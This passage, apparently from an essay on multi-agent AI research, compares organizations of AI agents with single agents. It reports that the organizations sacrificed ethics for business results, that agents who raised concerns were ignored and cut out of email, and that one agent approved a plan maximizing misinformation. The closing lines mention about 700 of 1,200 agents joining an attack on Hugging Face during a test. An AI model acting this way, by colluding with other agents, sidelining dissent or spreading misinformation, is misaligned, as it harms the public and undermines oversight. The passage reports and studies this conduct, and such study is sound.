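With Opus 4.1, organizations did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents in all three settings. Single agents refused to write harmful proposals more often, and refusals counted as perfectly ethical, but they explained only about 22 percent of the ethics gap. People rated 74 of the consultancy proposals without knowing their source, and they too found the organizations' proposals less ethical, with an average score of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

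Shen and colleagues traced the gap partly to the division of labor. A single agent saw the whole problem and always considered ethics, whereas agents in an organization usually did not if they only had to search the web or project revenue. When agents did raise concerns, other agents ignored them and stopped emailing them. In one run of the news task, an agent approved another agent's plan that maximized misinformation, although it had designed a more balanced system itself.

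The AI organizations gave up more ethics for business results than the lone agents did, which makes them look more single-minded. But their members had not come to care less about ethics. They neglected it because it was nobody's job. American supply officers in 1942 likewise looked after their own programs and neglected the needs of others, although they all wanted to win the war. A team of agents with identical weights may therefore make different trade-offs than one of them would alone, and a group can seem to have one goal because its members neglect the others.

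This pattern doesn't appear to hold for all AI organizations. The gap almost disappeared with Opus 4.5 in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, though it persisted in the news task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini showed no consistent gap. GPT-5 mini's organizations did worse at business than single agents because their members often failed to send emails in the right format. Where organizations did better at business, it may have been partly because they tried more approaches, which would have helped them regardless of their members' values.

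About 700 of the 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. This is very weak evidence that those 700 shared values, because agents with different aims could all have joined if they thought it would help them with the test.
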